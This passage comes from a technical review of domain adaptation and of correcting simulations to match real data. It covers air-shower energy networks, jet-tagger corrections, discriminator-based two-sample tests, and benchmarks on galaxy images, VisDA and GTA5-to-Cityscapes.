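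When the wrong pulse shape was added as a third mismatch, reweighting could increase the error. For k = 3 − 0.2E and the worst guess, the spectrum error was about 0.12 with reweighting, compared with 0.07 without adaptation. The ordinary adversary did even worse than reweighting.

Kharuk improved on this by repeating the whole training, each time using the predicted spectrum as the next guess. In this difficult case, a few rounds reduced the error from 0.113 to 0.045. In an easier case, with k = 3 + 0.2E, repeating the training raised the error slightly, from 0.055 to 0.062. Kharuk recommends stopping when the predicted spectrum barely changes between rounds. This rule is practical, but a nearly stable spectrum can still be slightly wrong, as the easier case shows.

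#### Where the adversary acts

The best place for the adversary depends on the mismatch. When only the pulse shape and the spectrum were wrong, a reweighted adversary given the whole shower's representation reached an error of about 0.01 with a good guess. With a guess 0.3 too high, its error was higher than the 0.057 obtained without adaptation. A reweighted adversary that compared single stations had an error of about 0.035 for every guess.

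The most accurate method for this combination first trained the layers that process pulses, using adversarial training without energy labels. It then froze these layers and trained the rest of the network to estimate energy. After one or two updates of the guess, its error was about 0.01 for all three starting guesses that Kharuk tried.

An adversary that compares single stations is harmful when the simulation has both the wrong pulse shape and the wrong slope, meaning how the signal falls with distance from the shower. This adversary doesn't receive the station's distance, so it cannot separate the two errors. In a test with both errors and the correct spectrum, adapting the pulse layers with only this adversary produced three times as much spectrum error as using an adversary that compares whole showers.

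Kharuk also tried to match representations separately within bins of predicted energy. This would solve the problem if the predicted energies were right, but a biased network puts real showers into the wrong bins. The loss then forces showers of different energies to have similar representations, which makes the bias worse.

### Should the network be adapted at all?

Adaptation did harm when only the spectrum differed, so physicists need to check before adapting whether anything else differs. An ordinary discriminator isn't enough, because it also responds to differences in the spectrum.

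Kharuk trains an *autoencoder* only on simulated showers. This network compresses each event into a short vector and then tries to reconstruct the event from it. If it reconstructs real showers as well as new simulated ones, the simulation probably contains showers like them, even if it contains too many or too few. In the benchmark, the ratio of the reconstruction error for real showers to that for simulated ones was 1.0 when only the spectrum differed, and about 20 when the pulse shape or the slope was wrong.

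If the test finds no mismatch, Kharuk recommends leaving the network as it is. If the test finds a mismatch and physicists trust their guess of the spectrum, ordinary adversarial training is the best choice. If they don't trust their guess, they should use the reweighted adversary or, for a mismatch confined to single stations, first train the layers that process single stations.

However, the test misses differences that make a real shower look like a simulated shower of another energy. Suppose every real shower produced 10% less signal at all stations than a simulated shower of the same energy. Each real shower would look just like a simulated one of slightly lower energy, so the autoencoder would reconstruct it well, but the network would underestimate every energy by 10%. No comparison of unlabelled samples can distinguish this error from a real difference in the spectrum. Physicists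 would need some showers whose energies they had measured in another way.

### Does the correction hold outside its control region?

Control regions provide some of this missing information, but a correction that works in a control region can still fail in the analysis that uses it.

The correction for each type of jet assumes that the tagger's scores for that type have the same distribution in the control region as in the analysis. Kim and Yang call this assumption transferability. It can fail if the jets in the control region differ from those in the analysis in momentum, direction or surroundings.

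For example, suppose the correct scale factor is 0.95 for isolated jets and 0.85 for jets in crowded events, and the simulated efficiency is the same for both. If 90% of the jets in the control region are isolated, physicists measure an average scale factor of 0.94. If they apply it to an analysis where only 30% of the jets are isolated, the correct average is 0.88, so the predicted efficiency is 7% too high even though the measurement in the control region was correct.

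A different underlying spectrum can also invalidate a correction, as the earlier example with normal distributions showed. Gambhir and colleagues found the same for the combined mass of the two most energetic jets in a collision. They used ordinary collisions, whose number falls steeply with this mass, to derive a transport map from a fast detector simulation to a full simulation of the CMS detector, which stood in for data. The map worked well on those collisions.

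They then reweighted the same collisions so that the true masses formed a narrow peak at 2.8 TeV, as a heavy new particle would produce. On this sample, the map moved the simulated masses too far. The corrected simulation matched the stand-in for data better than the uncorrected simulation did, but still poorly. The detector simulations hadn't changed, so the failure came entirely from the different spectrum.

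This happens because the map compares measured masses, which depend on both the true masses and the detector's errors. In a steeply falling spectrum, many events at a given measured mass are lighter events whose mass the detector measured too high. The map therefore includes an effect of the falling spectrum that is absent from a narrow peak.

Physicists can look for such failures by deriving a correction in one region and testing it in another. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues suggest splitting the data along physical lines, for example by energy or by experiment. Random halves are less useful because they have the same composition. CMS did this kind of check when it derived its photon correction from electrons and tested it on real photons.

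### Can a correction hide a discovery?

Sometimes the difference between model and data is what physicists are looking for. In 1998, two teams set out to measure how quickly the expansion of the universe was slowing down and found that it was speeding up. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues use this example to show that a wrong model can lead to a discovery. But a flexible correction can remove the difference that would have led to the discovery, as in the earlier example of an unknown particle in the control region.

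Suppose a simulation predicts 100 background events above a certain score, and the data contain 150 because a new particle adds 50. The background typically fluctuates by about 10, so the excess is 5 standard deviations, the usual threshold for claiming a discovery in particle physics. If the new particle also increases the number of such events in the control region by 10%, matching the simulation to that region raises the prediction to 110, and the excess shrinks to 3.8 standard deviations.

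Leaving the simulation uncorrected has the opposite risk, since an error in the model can look like a discovery. In 2014, the BICEP2 telescope team announced that it had detected gravitational waves from the early universe, but researchers later attributed the signal to dust in our galaxy.

Physicists use several safeguards:

- *Sidebands.* A new particle often appears as a narrow peak in a mass distribution. Physicists can fit the background on either side of the peak and interpolate between them. This works if the background is smooth and the sidebands contain little signal.
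- *Blind analysis.* Physicists hide the result until they have finished the correction, so that they cannot adjust it towards the answer they expect. They may leave out the most sensitive data, add an unknown offset to the result or work with synthetic data. Blinding doesn't stop a correction from absorbing a signal if the correction uses data that contain it.
- *Separate data.* Physicists can choose the correction with one set of data and make the measurement with another. According to Cruz-Martinez and colleagues, the split is often incomplete, because data from regions rich in background are used for both.
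- *Closure tests with altered data.* Physicists create artificial data under different physical assumptions and run the whole analysis on them. If they add 50 signal events and find an excess of only 40 after the correction, they know that it absorbs a fifth of such a signal.

Closure tests only cover effects that someone thought to simulate. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues recommend testing any plausible physical explanation for a discrepancy before applying a correction that removes it. Independent experiments provide another check. ATLAS and CMS often make the same measurement separately and don't share their results before publication.

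## What does a discriminator network reveal about agreement?

After correcting a simulation, physicists often train a discriminator on all the features at once to check whether the simulation now agrees with the data. A low AUC doesn't establish agreement, because a poor discriminator can miss differences that remain. Even when the AUC is high, the difference the discriminator found may have no effect on the measurement.

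### The classifier two-sample test

Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, worked out how to use a discriminator as a statistical test, an idea they trace to a 2003 paper by Jerome Friedman. The test has five steps:

1. Take equal numbers of simulated and real examples, and label each one with the sample it came from.
2. Shuffle them and split them into a training half and a test half.
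3. Train a discriminator on the training half.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test half.
5. Calculate the p-value, which is the probability of an accuracy at least this high if both samples came from the same distribution.

If the two distributions are the same, no discriminator can do better than guessing. A discriminator's accuracy on n test examples is then approximately normal with mean ½ and standard deviation 1/(2√n), which gives the p-value.

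In the earlier example, each of 128 independent features is shifted by 0.2 standard deviations. With 1,000 test examples, random guessing is right 50% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points. The best discriminator that uses only one feature is right 54.0% of the time (AUC 0.556), which is 2.5 standard deviations above chance and gives a p-value of 0.006. The best one that uses all 128 features is right 87.1% of the time (AUC 0.945), which is 23 standard deviations above chance.

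The test can easily miss a small difference. At a significance level of 5%, the formula that Lopez-Paz and Oquab derive gives the one-feature discriminator an 81% probability of detecting the shift with 1,000 test examples, but only 20% with 100. Setting aside more examples for testing makes the test more sensitive but leaves fewer for training the discriminator.

*Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) lists two drawbacks of accuracy: the comparison leaves out the training examples, and accuracy records only whether each prediction is right or wrong. The AUC avoids the second problem because it uses the ranking of the scores. For a discriminator that does no better than chance, the AUC has a standard deviation of about 1/√(6n) when each sample has n test examples. In the example above, with 500 test examples per sample, the one-feature AUC of 0.556 is 3.1 standard deviations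 above chance, compared with 2.5 for the accuracy.

### Why an AUC of 0.5 can be misleading

A trained discriminator gives only a lower limit on the difference between two samples. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation*, state this in terms of the *total variation distance*, the largest possible difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same region. If the best possible discriminator has accuracy A, this distance is 2A − 1. A less accurate discriminator gives a smaller value.

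In the example, the total variation distance is 2 × 0.871 − 1 = 0.74, but a discriminator trained on only one feature would give an estimate of 0.08. If A really were 51%, the simulated efficiency of any cut would be right to within 2 percentage points, but nobody knows whether a trained discriminator is the best possible one.

A discriminator can have a low AUC because its form cannot capture the difference between simulation and data. In the earlier two-feature example, the two differ only in the correlation between the features, which is 0.8 in simulation and 0.5 in data. A linear discriminator, which computes a weighted sum of the features, has an AUC of exactly 0.5 however many examples it is trained on. One that uses the absolute difference between the features reaches 0.64.

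Another reason is a lack of training examples. In the 128-feature example, a linear discriminator that has to learn the direction of the shift reaches an AUC of about 0.74 with 10 training examples from each sample. With 100 it reaches 0.90, and the best possible AUC is 0.945.

The effect also appears in practice. *CaloChallenge 2022* (2024) compared fast generative models that imitate Geant4, a slow and detailed simulation of particle showers. It trained one discriminator on the energy in every detector cell and another on summary features calculated from those energies, such as shower width. The summary features contain no information that the cell energies lack. Yet for six of the models tested on pion showers, the discriminator trained on summary features had the higher AUC, so the one trained on cell energies must have missed something. On two larger data sets, replacing the simple network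 with a convolutional one raised the AUC to nearly 1 for many models.

A discriminator's AUC also depends on its inputs. *CaloFlow for CaloChallenge Dataset 1* (2022) reports AUCs of 0.701 and 0.739 for two versions of its generator when the discriminator received every calorimeter cell, and 0.551 and 0.556 when it received summary features. Both pairs are valid, but the second doesn't reflect errors in the fine details of the showers.

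### Why a high AUC may not matter

The AUC doesn't measure how far apart two samples are. If every real value is slightly larger than every simulated one, the AUC is 1, and it stays at 1 if the gap grows a thousandfold. Because of this limit, the stronger discriminator in *CaloChallenge 2022* gave many models nearly the same AUC, so the paper ranked them with the weaker one.

Lopez-Paz and Oquab found an extreme case when they tested networks that generate pictures of bedrooms and faces. Discriminators given the pixels separated real from generated pictures almost perfectly, however good the pictures looked, because the generators left a faint checkerboard pattern. Giving the discriminators features from a network trained to recognise objects in photographs produced a more useful ranking of the generators, because such features mostly reflect a picture's content.

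A distance also doesn't show whether an error matters. Suppose a tagger uses only the first of 128 features, which follows N(2,1) for signal in simulation, and accepts values above 1. The table shows three ways real signal could differ from simulated signal.

| Error in the simulation | Best AUC | Earth mover's distance | Signal kept in simulation | Signal kept in data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real values 0.2 lower in all features | 0.945 | 2.26 | 84.1% | 78.8% |
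| Real values 2.26 lower in the first feature only | 0.945 | 2.26 | 84.1% | 10.3% |
| Real values 2.26 lower in the last feature only | 0.945 | 2.26 | 84.1% | 84.1% |

The AUC and the earth mover's distance are each the same in all three cases, but the error in the predicted efficiency ranges from none to a factor of eight. Only a comparison of the tagger's own scores reveals the difference.

The p-value is an even worse guide to the size of an error, because it also depends on the number of examples. With a million test examples, a discriminator can detect a shift of 0.0125 standard deviations in a single feature with a significance of 5 sigma. In the one-feature example, this shift would lower the signal efficiency from 84.1% to 83.8%. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues point out that comparing distributions shows whether a model is detectably wrong, but not whether the error matters for a given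 measurement.

A discriminator can, however, show where two samples differ. *How to Understand Limitations of Generative Networks* (2023) recommends examining the distribution of the weights f/(1 − f), calculated from the score f as in reweighting. These weights contain all the information in the AUC and more. For example, an AUC of 0.55 could arise because 10% of real events lie in a region that the simulation leaves empty, which gives those events enormous weights. It could also arise because one feature is off by 0.18 standard deviations everywhere, in which case almost all weights lie between 0.7 and 1.4. The first error may be a missing process, while the second looks more like a small calibration error.

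### Old and fresh discriminators in *Mind the Gap*

Algren and colleagues used two kinds of discriminator to test their transport map, which corrects an inner layer of a jet tagger. They trained the first kind to separate the uncorrected simulation from the stand-in for data. The two samples barely overlapped in the inner layer, differed less in later layers, and differed least in the ten output scores.

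They then applied these old discriminators to the corrected simulation without retraining them. The discriminators could barely distinguish it from real data. A small difference remained in the corrected layer, but the AUC was 0.5 for the last hidden layer and the output scores.

This result is encouraging, but it is a weak test because an old discriminator detects only the differences that existed before the correction. In the 128-feature example, the best discriminator adds up all the features. Suppose a map should add 0.2 to every simulated feature but instead adds 0.4 to half of them and leaves the rest unchanged. The sum is now right, so the old discriminator has an AUC of exactly 0.5. But every feature is still wrong by 0.2, half of them too high and half too low, and a newly trained discriminator would again reach 0.945.

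Algren and colleagues trained new discriminators, with about a million parameters each, to separate the corrected simulation from the stand-in for data. The AUC was close to 1 in the corrected layer and about 0.5 in the last hidden layer. They write that the map either failed to remove some differences or introduced new ones.

With this many features, small errors in each can bring the AUC close to 1. In the 128-feature example, raising each shift from 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations would raise the best AUC from 0.945 to 0.99.

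#### Why the difference can disappear

The layers between the corrected layer and the last hidden one are a fixed function h that processes simulated and real jets in the same way, so they cannot make the two samples more distinguishable. If a discriminator D separates h(z) in simulation from h(z) in data, then D(h(z)) separates z with the same AUC. The best AUC for z is therefore at least as high as the best AUC for h(z), and it can be much higher because h may discard the information that distinguishes the samples.

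This rule is a form of the *data processing inequality*. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) explains why it can appear to fail in practice. Decrypting a message adds no information, but it makes the information much easier to use. Similarly, a real discriminator can do better with processed inputs, as one did with the summary features in *CaloChallenge 2022*.

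The simplest explanation for the result in *Mind the Gap* is that the head discards the remaining differences. In principle, the head could instead encode them in a form the discriminator failed to detect. Algren and colleagues separately compared the physics discriminants and found good agreement, which makes this possibility less likely to matter.

#### What this means for a new head

Algren and colleagues conclude that the remaining differences are "inconsequential for the final classification task". This is fair for the existing head and ordinary jets. But a new head would take the corrected layer as its input, and a fresh discriminator can separate the two samples almost perfectly on that layer. A cut on the discriminator's output, for example, would accept nearly all corrected simulated jets and hardly any real ones.

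Training a head to recognise types of jets does not specifically reward learning such a cut, so the head may work well, but physicists would still need to compare its scores in simulation and data.

The risk is greater if the new head trains on a mixture of corrected and uncorrected jets. Suppose only ordinary jets have a map, and someone trains a head to separate corrected ordinary jets from uncorrected top jets. If the map leaves a recognisable trace, the head can learn to identify ordinary jets by it. Real ordinary jets don't have this trace, so the head would do worse on data than on simulation. Training the head on uncorrected simulation and applying the map only afterwards would avoid this problem.

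### Why the adversary's loss is uninformative

Conversely, a discriminator in adversarial training often finds no difference when one exists. Kharuk studied this in the air-shower benchmark, using the test in which the simulation has the wrong slope but the right energy spectrum. The discriminator's loss settled at ln 2 ≈ 0.693 whether or not the adaptation had worked. This is the loss of a discriminator that gives every example a score of 0.5.

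Kharuk then froze the network and trained a logistic regression, a simple linear discriminator, on its representations of half of the showers. On the other half, the discriminator separated simulated from real showers with 83% accuracy when the network had not been adapted and 94% accuracy after successful adaptation.

The adversary had a hidden layer, so it was more flexible than the logistic regression that succeeded. It presumably failed because it was trained on a representation that was continually adjusted to defeat it, while the logistic regression was trained on a fixed one. Lopez-Paz and Oquab similarly warn that the discriminator trained alongside the generator in a generative adversarial network can be a poor test of the final result, because it may have overfitted to particular flaws.

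The error in the predicted spectrum fell by a factor of ten, so adaptation worked even though the discriminator's accuracy rose from 83% to 94%. The network learned to allow for the slope, so its representation has to contain the slope, and a discriminator can use it to tell which sample a shower comes from. The predictions agree with the true energies in both samples even though the representations differ, so a fresh discriminator on the representation is the wrong test of adaptation here.

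### Choosing a setting without labels

If neither the adversary's loss nor a fresh discriminator shows whether adaptation worked, physicists need another way to choose its strength λ. Kharuk compared four signals that require no target labels, using showers with the wrong pulse shape and slope. Kharuk ranked different settings by each signal and by the true error in the predicted spectrum. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means they are reversed.

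| Signal | What it measures | Rank correlation with the true error |
|---|---|---|
| Separability | Accuracy of a fresh logistic regression on the representation | 0.3 |
| Conditional discrepancy | Difference between representations within bins of predicted energy | 0.77 |
| Consistency under small changes | Stability of one network's predictions when the input changes in ways that shouldn't affect the energy | −0.4 to −0.7 |
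| Agreement between seeds | Difference between the spectra predicted by networks that started from different random weights | 1.00 |

Separability is a poor measure of a network's quality because a good network may need to keep the features that distinguish simulation from real data. The conditional discrepancy seems better, but it can also mislead because a biased network sorts showers into the wrong energy bins. The network without adaptation, which the ranking excludes, had the lowest discrepancy but the worst spectrum. Consistency under small changes is not a reliable measure either, since a network can give the same wrong answer each time.

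Agreement between seeds works better because unstable adversarial training usually leads to different results each time. But the smallest disagreement isn't always the best. When λ is close to zero, the adversary has no effect and all networks make nearly the same mistake. As λ increases, the disagreement rises to a peak, falls to a minimum and then rises again as training becomes unstable. Kharuk's full procedure is therefore:

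1. Use the autoencoder test to decide whether to adapt at all.
2. Train several networks with different random seeds for each value of λ.
3. Reject a value of λ if more than 30% of its networks have an error on labelled simulation over three times the error without adaptation.
4. Calculate the average earth mover's distance between the spectra that the remaining networks predict for the real showers.
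5. Choose the value of λ at the minimum beyond the peak.

In every case that Kharuk studied, this rule gave a spectrum error within 25% of the best that any λ could achieve. This is a strong result for a rule that uses no target labels, although all the cases come from the same simplified benchmark. Even the best λ can give a bad result, as it did for the ordinary adversary when both the slope and the spectrum were wrong. Networks with different seeds can also share a bias, for example towards the physicist's guess of the spectrum.

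### Other measures of agreement

Cruz-Martinez and colleagues compare discriminators with several other measures and recommend using more than one, because each can miss errors that another detects.

| Measure | What it compares | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminator | How well a trained network separates the samples | Depends on the training and doesn't measure a distance |
| Earth mover's (Wasserstein) distance | How far examples have to move on average | Takes too much computation with many features |
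| Sliced Wasserstein distance | The average earth mover's distance along many directions | Can miss errors that affect only a few directions |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | Similarity within and between the samples | Depends on the choice of kernel |
| Chi-squared | The number of examples in each bin of a histogram | Practical for only a few features, and correlated bins need a reliable covariance matrix |

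The sliced distance is fast to compute because in one dimension the earth mover's distance only requires sorting the values. But averaging over directions makes the sliced distance small when there are many features. In the 128-feature example, the full distance is 2.26 and the sliced distance is about 0.16. A sliced distance is hard to interpret unless researchers know how large it would be by chance.

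Grossi, Letizia and Torre (2024), in *Refereeing the Referees*, describe a practical way to find the smallest error that each measure can detect. They first compare many pairs of samples from the same reference distribution to see how much each measure varies by chance. They then distort the reference by a growing amount until the measure detects the distortion.

Grossi and colleagues tested measures of the difference between two samples on artificial distributions with up to 100 features and on simulated gluon jets. Measures based on one-dimensional comparisons, including the sliced Wasserstein distance, were generally about as sensitive as more complicated ones and required much less computation. One of these measures compares each feature separately, so it can't detect an error that affects only correlations, but the sliced measures can because they also compare the samples along directions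 that combine features. The study didn't include trained discriminators, but Grossi and colleagues suggest using simple tests as benchmarks for them, since a discriminator may react strongly to minor differences.

The kernel width in the maximum mean discrepancy is often set to the median distance between examples, as in *Minimax-Optimal Two-Sample Test with Sliced Wasserstein* (2025). A discriminator instead learns which features to compare. In one test, Lopez-Paz and Oquab used a small network to distinguish papers on learning theory from papers on deep learning. The network detected the difference in all 500 trials, while the maximum mean discrepancy detected it in 88% of trials. On photographs of facial expressions, both methods detected the difference in almost every trial.

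#### Testing whether samples are close enough

All these tests normally check whether two distributions are identical. No simulation is perfect, so with enough data they always detect a difference. *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2025) instead tests whether the distance between two distributions is larger than a chosen tolerance ε.

A *permutation test* calculates a p-value by shuffling the labels "simulation" and "data" many times and recalculating the distance each time. The shuffled results show how large the distance would be by chance if the distributions were identical, so the method doesn't work when the hypothesis being tested allows them to differ by up to ε. Zhou and colleagues instead calculate the threshold from a formula for how much the measured distance varies when the true distance is exactly ε.

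They also found that two pairs of distributions can have the same maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) although one pair is easier to tell apart. They propose dividing by a term that depends on how concentrated the samples are:

NAMMD = MMD² / (4K − E[k(z, z′)] − E[k(z\*, z\*′)]),

where K is the largest value of the kernel k, and the two averages are the similarities within each sample. For the kernels they consider, the result lies between 0 and 1. If both samples are tightly concentrated, the denominator is smaller and the same discrepancy counts for more.

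The tolerance is still hard to choose. Zhou and colleagues suggest setting it from two samples whose difference is known to be acceptable. For a tagger, these could be two simulations that give nearly the same efficiencies. Even then, an error of the same size in another direction could affect the tagger more, as in the example with three equal AUCs.

### A testing procedure

These results suggest the following procedure for testing a correction:

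1. *Decide how large an error matters.* In the one-feature example, suppose the signal efficiency has to be right to within 1%. This corresponds to a shift of 0.035 standard deviations, for which the best AUC is 0.51. To detect it at 3 standard deviations, physicists need about 15,000 test examples from each sample.
2. *Set aside new examples.* These should have played no part in training the classifier or deriving the correction. Both samples should have the same class proportions and momentum distribution as far as possible, because a discriminator also reacts to differences in these.
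3. *Measure the chance level.* Train discriminators to separate two samples from the same simulation, and record how much the AUC varies.
4. *Check the discriminator's sensitivity.* Add the error from step 1 to one of these samples and see whether the discriminator detects it. If it doesn't, use more examples or a different network.
5. *Train fresh discriminators after the correction.* Test both the corrected layer and the final scores with at least two types of network. Repeat each training several times and give the average and the spread, as *CaloClouds II* (2023) does with ten trainings.
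6. *Look at where the samples differ.* Examples with very large or very small weights may point to a missing process or a badly simulated region.
7. *Compare the quantities that the analysis uses.* These include the efficiency at each cut and the distribution of scores, preferably also in a control region that didn't contribute to the correction.

The two most important results are the fresh discriminator's AUC in the corrected layer and the agreement of the scores.

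| AUC in the corrected layer | Scores in simulation and data | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| At chance | Agree | Use the correction, including for new heads, within the sensitivity from step 4 |
| Above chance | Agree | Use the correction only with heads whose scores have passed the test |
| Above chance | Disagree | Improve the correction, or correct the scores separately |
| At chance | Disagree | Train a better discriminator, because the corrected layer must also contain a difference |

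## How well do these methods work outside particle physics?

Researchers who work with photographs, images of galaxies or conversations can test a correction directly because people can label the real examples, whereas nobody can look at a real jet and see which particle started it. The researchers withhold these labels during training, then use them to measure the classifier's accuracy. Most studies report only this accuracy, and not whether the simulation correctly predicts the classifier's error rates on real data, which is what matters most in particle physics.

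### Simulated and real galaxies

Telescope surveys photograph far more galaxies than people can sort by hand. Brauer, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *From Simulations to Surveys*, trained a network to sort them into elliptical, spiral and irregular galaxies. The training images show 3,232 galaxies from TNG50, a simulation of how galaxies form, with added blur and sky noise to imitate a telescope. Flips and rotations brought the total to 25,856 images. The test used 6,416 real images from the Sloan Digital Sky Survey, labeled by volunteers in the Galaxy Zoo project. The study kept only galaxies with clear votes, which makes the labels more reliable but the test easier than sorting a whole survey.

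The best network was pretrained on ordinary photographs. It then trained on simulated labels alone for 20 epochs. After that, a distance-based loss also pulled the representations of simulated and real galaxies together. The loss weights were adjusted automatically during training, as in SIDDA. Another term measured the distance from each simulated galaxy to its nearest real one and penalised the largest of these distances, so training concentrated on the simulated galaxies with the poorest match.

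Accuracy on real galaxies rose from 46.8% without adaptation to 87.3% with it. Plain adversarial training reached 86.5%, and a distance-based loss with fixed weights reached 85.0%, according to the project page of *From Simulations to Surveys*. Adding an adaptation loss therefore mattered much more than which one was used.

The size of the gain is uncertain because the network without adaptation trained unstably and stopped early. The abstract on the project page gives that network's accuracy as about 61%, not 46.8%, so adaptation added roughly 25 or 40 percentage points, depending on which figure is more representative. Pandya and colleagues also report improvements of up to about 40% in tests of SIDDA on simple shapes, digits, real galaxies and satellite images. In the best cases, errors in the predicted probabilities on the target data fell by more than a factor of ten.

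#### What accuracy hides

Brauer and colleagues also report the *macro-F1*, which rose from 0.298 to 0.626. The F1 of a class combines its efficiency and purity:

F1 = 2 × efficiency × purity / (efficiency + purity).

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Suppose 80% of the galaxies in a three-class dataset are spirals and a network labels every galaxy a spiral. Its accuracy is 80%, but its F1 is 0.89 for spirals and 0 for the other two classes, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.30.

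After adaptation, the F1 scores for spiral, elliptical and irregular galaxies add up to 1.88. If spirals scored 0.93 and ellipticals 0.80, for example, irregulars would score only 0.15. Spirals dominate the sample and irregulars are the rarest class, so the network can reach 87% accuracy while recognising irregulars poorly. This would be a serious problem for a study of galaxy mergers, because the irregular class includes merging galaxies.

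Matching the two samples can itself make a classifier worse at identifying a rare class. Suppose irregular galaxies make up 10% of the simulation but 3% of the survey. If the representations match perfectly and the head classifies every simulated galaxy correctly, it also labels 10% of the real galaxies irregular. At least 70% of these labels are wrong, so the F1 score for irregular galaxies cannot exceed 0.46, although the overall accuracy could still be 93%.

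Adaptation reduced a discriminator's AUC from 1.00 to 0.514, but this test can't reliably detect small differences between the two samples. Brauer and colleagues set aside 10% of the simulated galaxies, about 323, for testing. With that many test examples from each sample, the AUC varies by about 0.02 by chance. A shift of 0.1 standard deviations in one feature would raise the best possible AUC to only 0.53, so the test could easily miss it.

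### Recognising objects after training on renderings

VisDA-2017 is a standard test of adaptation from computer graphics to photographs. According to *COSMO* (2026), the usual version has 12 object classes, 152,397 rendered source images and 55,388 real target images. Many recent methods for it are *source-free*, meaning they start with a network trained on the renderings and adapt it using only unlabelled target images. They typically train the network on *pseudo-labels*, which are its own predictions for the target images, so it may reinforce its own mistakes.

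In *Safeguarding Mutual Correction in Source-Free Domain Adaptation via Cut Statistics*, Lee and Lee (2026) correct such mistakes with a second model, a large vision-language network trained on images and text. For each target image, they compute a *cut statistic* for both models, which is the weighted fraction of the image's nearest neighbours that the model puts in a different class from the image itself. If the statistic is 10% for one model and 40% for the other, the first model teaches the second. Lee and Lee found that accuracy falls as the statistic rises, so it can be used to choose which model to trust without labels.

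*Source-Free Domain Adaptation by Optimizing Batch-Wise Cosine Similarity* (2026) compares source-free methods that use the same type of network. Averaged across the classes, SHOT, a 2020 method, recognises 82.9% of the real objects, and the paper's own method recognises 88.0%. Lee and Lee report better results than earlier methods on several benchmarks, but their gain comes partly from knowledge in the vision-language model that was not in the renderings.

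The method with the 88.0% average again does poorly on one class, recognising only 47.0% of trucks. An older method in the same comparison has a lower average, 83.5%, but recognises 74.7% of trucks, so it is the better of the two for detecting them.

### Labelling street scenes after training on a video game

In the second benchmark, GTA5-to-Cityscapes, a network labels every pixel of a street scene as road, car, person or one of 16 other classes. *Causal-Tune* (2025) lists 24,966 images from a video game, and 2,975 training and 500 test photographs of real streets. The usual score is the *mean intersection over union* (mIoU). For each class, it divides the number of pixels that the network correctly assigns to that class by the number that either the network or the true labels assign to it, then averages these ratios over all classes.

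*Structured prototype regularization for synthetic-to-real driving scene parsing* (2026) lists early results in which a 2017 network scored 37.1 without adaptation, and three adaptation methods from 2018 and 2019 raised this to between 42.4 and 46.5. The best of the three improved large classes most, raising the score for road from 53.8 to 92.3 and for car from 44.1 to 84.3. But the score for cyclists and other riders fell from 35.3 to 27.2, and the score for trains was only 2.2.

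Scores are now much higher. In *What is the Added Value of UDA in the VFM Era?*, Englert, Kerssies and Dubbelman (2025) asked how much of the improvement comes from adaptation. UDA stands for unsupervised domain adaptation, and VFM for vision foundation model, a large network such as DINOv2 already trained on a huge collection of images. The table combines the early results with those that Englert and colleagues listed or measured.

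| Training data | Method | mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| Game images | 2017 network, no adaptation | 37.1 |
| Game images and unlabelled photographs | Best of the three early methods | 46.5 |
| Game images and unlabelled photographs | MIC, a more recent method | 75.9 |
| Game images and unlabelled photographs | Adapted DINOv2 | 79.1 |
| Three synthetic data sets | Larger DINOv2, no adaptation | 79.7 |
| All labelled photographs | Larger DINOv2 | 85.0 |

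The unadapted network in the fifth row beats every adapted network that learned from the game alone. It is also larger and was trained on more synthetic data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adaptation. Englert and colleagues compared networks of the same design with and without adaptation. Adaptation added about 8 points with weaker synthetic data, only 2 with stronger synthetic data, and none when the labelled training images were diverse real photographs.

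Most of the progress since 2019 therefore seems to come from better networks, pretraining and source data. This continued in 2026. *ICM* replaced MIC's main network with DINOv3, DINOv2's successor, which made MIC a much stronger baseline for adapting from ordinary street photographs to bad weather. *Dual-Foundation Models for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* added guidance from two pretrained models to MIC and gained 1.3 points on GTA5-to-Cityscapes.

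Adaptation itself has also changed. The method that Englert and colleagues tested works mainly through pseudo-labels:

1. A teacher network labels the pixels of an unlabelled photograph.
2. A student network trains on these labels and on the labelled synthetic images. A photograph counts more if the teacher is confident about more of its pixels.
3. The student also has to reproduce the teacher's labels when parts of the photograph are hidden.
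4. The teacher's weights slowly follow the student's, and the process repeats.

Another loss keeps the student's representation close to that of the original pretrained network. The method does not force synthetic and real images to have the same distribution, so it avoids the errors that perfect matching inevitably causes when class proportions differ. But if the teacher is confidently wrong about a class, the student learns the mistake.

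A small set of labelled real images can close the remaining gap. Englert and colleagues adapted a network from synthetic images to unlabelled photographs, then continued training with labels for one sixteenth of the Cityscapes training set, about 186 photographs. The network scored 85 mIoU, the same as with all 2,975 labels. The same method scored 83.5 with these 186 labels and no synthetic images, so most of the benefit came from the real labels and the pretrained network.

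### Choosing settings without target labels

Published accuracies often overstate what a user without target labels would get. Every adaptation method has settings, such as the strength λ, and researchers can easily choose the values that score best on the labelled test data. A *validator* estimates target accuracy without target labels, while an *oracle* uses the labels. *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) points out that anyone who has target labels should train on them, because that would improve the network more than using them only to choose settings.

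In a large comparison, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, found that, with an oracle, adaptation methods differed less in accuracy than earlier papers had suggested. The best validators at the time correlated poorly with accuracy, and replacing the oracle with a validator lowered accuracy far more than choosing a worse method did.

One type of validator estimates the error on the target by reweighting labelled source examples by the density ratio. *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2019) tested this on VisDA. With features from an unadapted network, the source and target samples were so far apart that the weights became unstable, which is the dilution problem again. Calculating the weights from the adapted features solved this, and the validator then picked the best of the settings tested. However, if adaptation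 has matched the wrong classes, the estimated error is wrong even though the weights look well behaved.

*SKADA-Bench* (2024) evaluates methods on several types of data with both an oracle and realistic validators, which shows how much a method depends on the oracle. Researchers could make the same comparison with agreement between random seeds, a validator that worked well in the air-shower benchmark.

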